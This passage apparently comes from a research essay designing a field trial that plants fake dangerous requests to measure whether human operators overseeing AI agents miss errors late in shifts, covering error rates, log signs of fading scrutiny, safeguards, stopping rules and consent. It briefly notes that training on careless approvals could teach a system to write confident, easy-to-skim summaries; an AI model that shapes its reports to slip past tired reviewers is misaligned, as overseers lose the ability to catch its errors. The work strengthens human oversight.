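Each operator needs to see ten planted errors early in her shifts and ten late. If 1% of requests contain a planted error, she would have to answer 2,000 requests to see all 20. At 100 requests an hour, that takes 20 hours, or five shifts if researchers count only the first and last two hours of each. A programmer who answers 30 requests an hour would need about 67 hours, or 17 shifts, which would fill most of a four-week period.

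| Planted share of requests | Requests per operator | Hours at 100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 40 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 20 |
| 5% | 400 | 4 |
| 10% | 200 | 2 |

Planting more errors shortens the trial, but people search differently when faults are common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls. At first, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained one, students found more of the Ts in the original 250 and took longer to decide that a display had no T. A further experiment suggested that students improved because Ts seemed more common, rather than because they received feedback on the extra displays.

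If a field trial planted faults in a tenth of requests, every team would be affected, so the comparison between teams would still be fair. But operators who expect faults that often may stay alert all day, leaving little decline for a remedy to reduce. The company might then reject a remedy that would have helped in ordinary work. Even planting faults in 1% of requests would probably far exceed the real rate of dangerous requests.

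The kind of planted error also matters. When students searched for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Eye tracking suggested that they looked more towards items resembling the common target, without inspecting more items overall. If every planted error is a command that deletes files, operators may get better at spotting deletions but not leaked documents. The planted errors should cover several kinds of fault, including some that look harmless until the operator checks earlier steps.

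Planted errors also vary in difficulty, as the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did. If the hard errors come late in the shift, operators will appear to tire even if they have not. Each error should appear early for some operators and late for others, and no operator should see the same one twice.

Some remedies change the number of requests, which makes it harder to decide how many errors to plant. Suppose a sandbox cuts requests from 100 an hour to 16. If researchers plant one error an hour in both groups, operators with the sandbox see an error in one of every 16 requests, and the others in one of every 100. The sandbox group might search harder just because errors are more frequent, and researchers would wrongly attribute the improvement to the sandbox. If researchers instead plant errors in 1% of requests in both groups, the sandbox group needs about six times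 as long to see the same number of errors.

### Signs of fading scrutiny in the logs

Planted errors test each operator about once an hour, while logs record every request. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several signs that an operator's attention may be fading, but most could also reflect growing skill or a better agent.

| Sign in the logs | If the operator is tiring | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
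| Review time falls while the approval rate holds | She has stopped reading closely | She knows the project and reads faster |
| Review time does not rise for complex requests | She treats every request alike | She knows which part of a long request matters |
| She disagrees with the agent less often | She approves by default | The agent makes fewer mistakes |
| She asks for less information when the stakes rise | She has stopped investigating | She already knows the answer |

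Reviewers can speed up and object less often without getting worse at spotting real problems. In the mammography study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, experts took 73.7 seconds per woman at the start of a session and 55.1 seconds by the 200th, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. A manager who watched only the logs might have ordered a break. Yet cancer detection held steady, and most of the recalls that disappeared had been false alarms. The experts had become more reluctant to recall women, without getting worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. They were highly trained and set their own pace, so operators of AI agents may not do as well.

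Inactivity is just as ambiguous. When Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed a silent defect, they spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% when they missed one. They may have been reading or thinking. Software that treated a pause in typing as inattention could have interrupted them while they were doing the job well. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with each person's usual rating. Among 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed another, ratings averaged 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed.

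A trial could show which signs of fatigue in the logs are worth tracking, because it would also have planted errors from the same hours. If operators miss more planted errors in hours when they review faster, review time is a useful warning sign for that job. If they don't, the company can stop tracking it. Until a trial has checked this, logs are better for deciding where to look than for judging whether a remedy works.

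Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. That may be sensible in ordinary work, but during the trial it would give extra rest to the teams that are supposed to go without it.

### Safeguards

The safest planted error is a request that exists only on the operator's screen. The harness records her answer and discards the request, so no command runs and nothing reaches an agent. Researchers also have to keep her answer from affecting the system later. For instance, an approval must not create a standing rule or enter the agent's training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training on careless approvals could teach a system to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. If an operator raises the alarm, someone on duty should be able to tell her within minutes that the request was a test.

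Real requests still need a second check, because the trial assumes that some operators will be missing errors by late afternoon. In every team, an automated reviewer could check dangerous actions after the operator has answered. The operator's decision would still count in the results, but the company would not depend on it alone.

Researchers should write the stopping rules before the trial begins. If a single planted action runs, planting stops everywhere until engineers find the cause. If a remedy contributes to a serious real error, such as an agent left unattended during a handover, teams return to their earlier arrangement. A committee independent of the company should examine the results partway through. Repeated checks make a false positive more likely, and five checks at the 5% level raise the chance of one to about 14%. The committee could therefore require much stronger evidence,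 such as *p* below 0.001, before ending the trial early because a remedy works. It should require less evidence to end the trial because a remedy seems to do harm.

The committee also needs a rule for what to do if the teams without a remedy perform poorly. If they stop only 20% of planted errors late in the shift, the company would know that its operators were missing most faults, and it should shorten shifts or add other checks even if that spoils the comparison.

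Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could evaluate operators' performance by reusing records of how they review requests. Monitoring can also make review time misleading, because an operator who knows that her manager tracks it can leave a request open for thirty seconds without reading it.

*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* reports that the CO-OPS researchers received no identifying details about readers. Removing names protects people less in a team of five, where shift times alone may identify someone. An outside research group should therefore hold the individual records, give the company results only for large groups, and delete the records on an agreed date. The company should promise in writing not to seek individual scores or use them in appraisals.

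Each operator should also decide for herself whether to consent, without her manager learning her answer, because researchers would test individual employees and ask how tired they were. In CO-OPS, the director of each screening centre gave consent, which was reasonable because the trial changed only the order of reading. Researchers should tell the operator that some requests will be fake, but not which ones. If she declines, she can still use her team's remedies as usual, and the software will plant no errors in her work and send the researchers none of her data.
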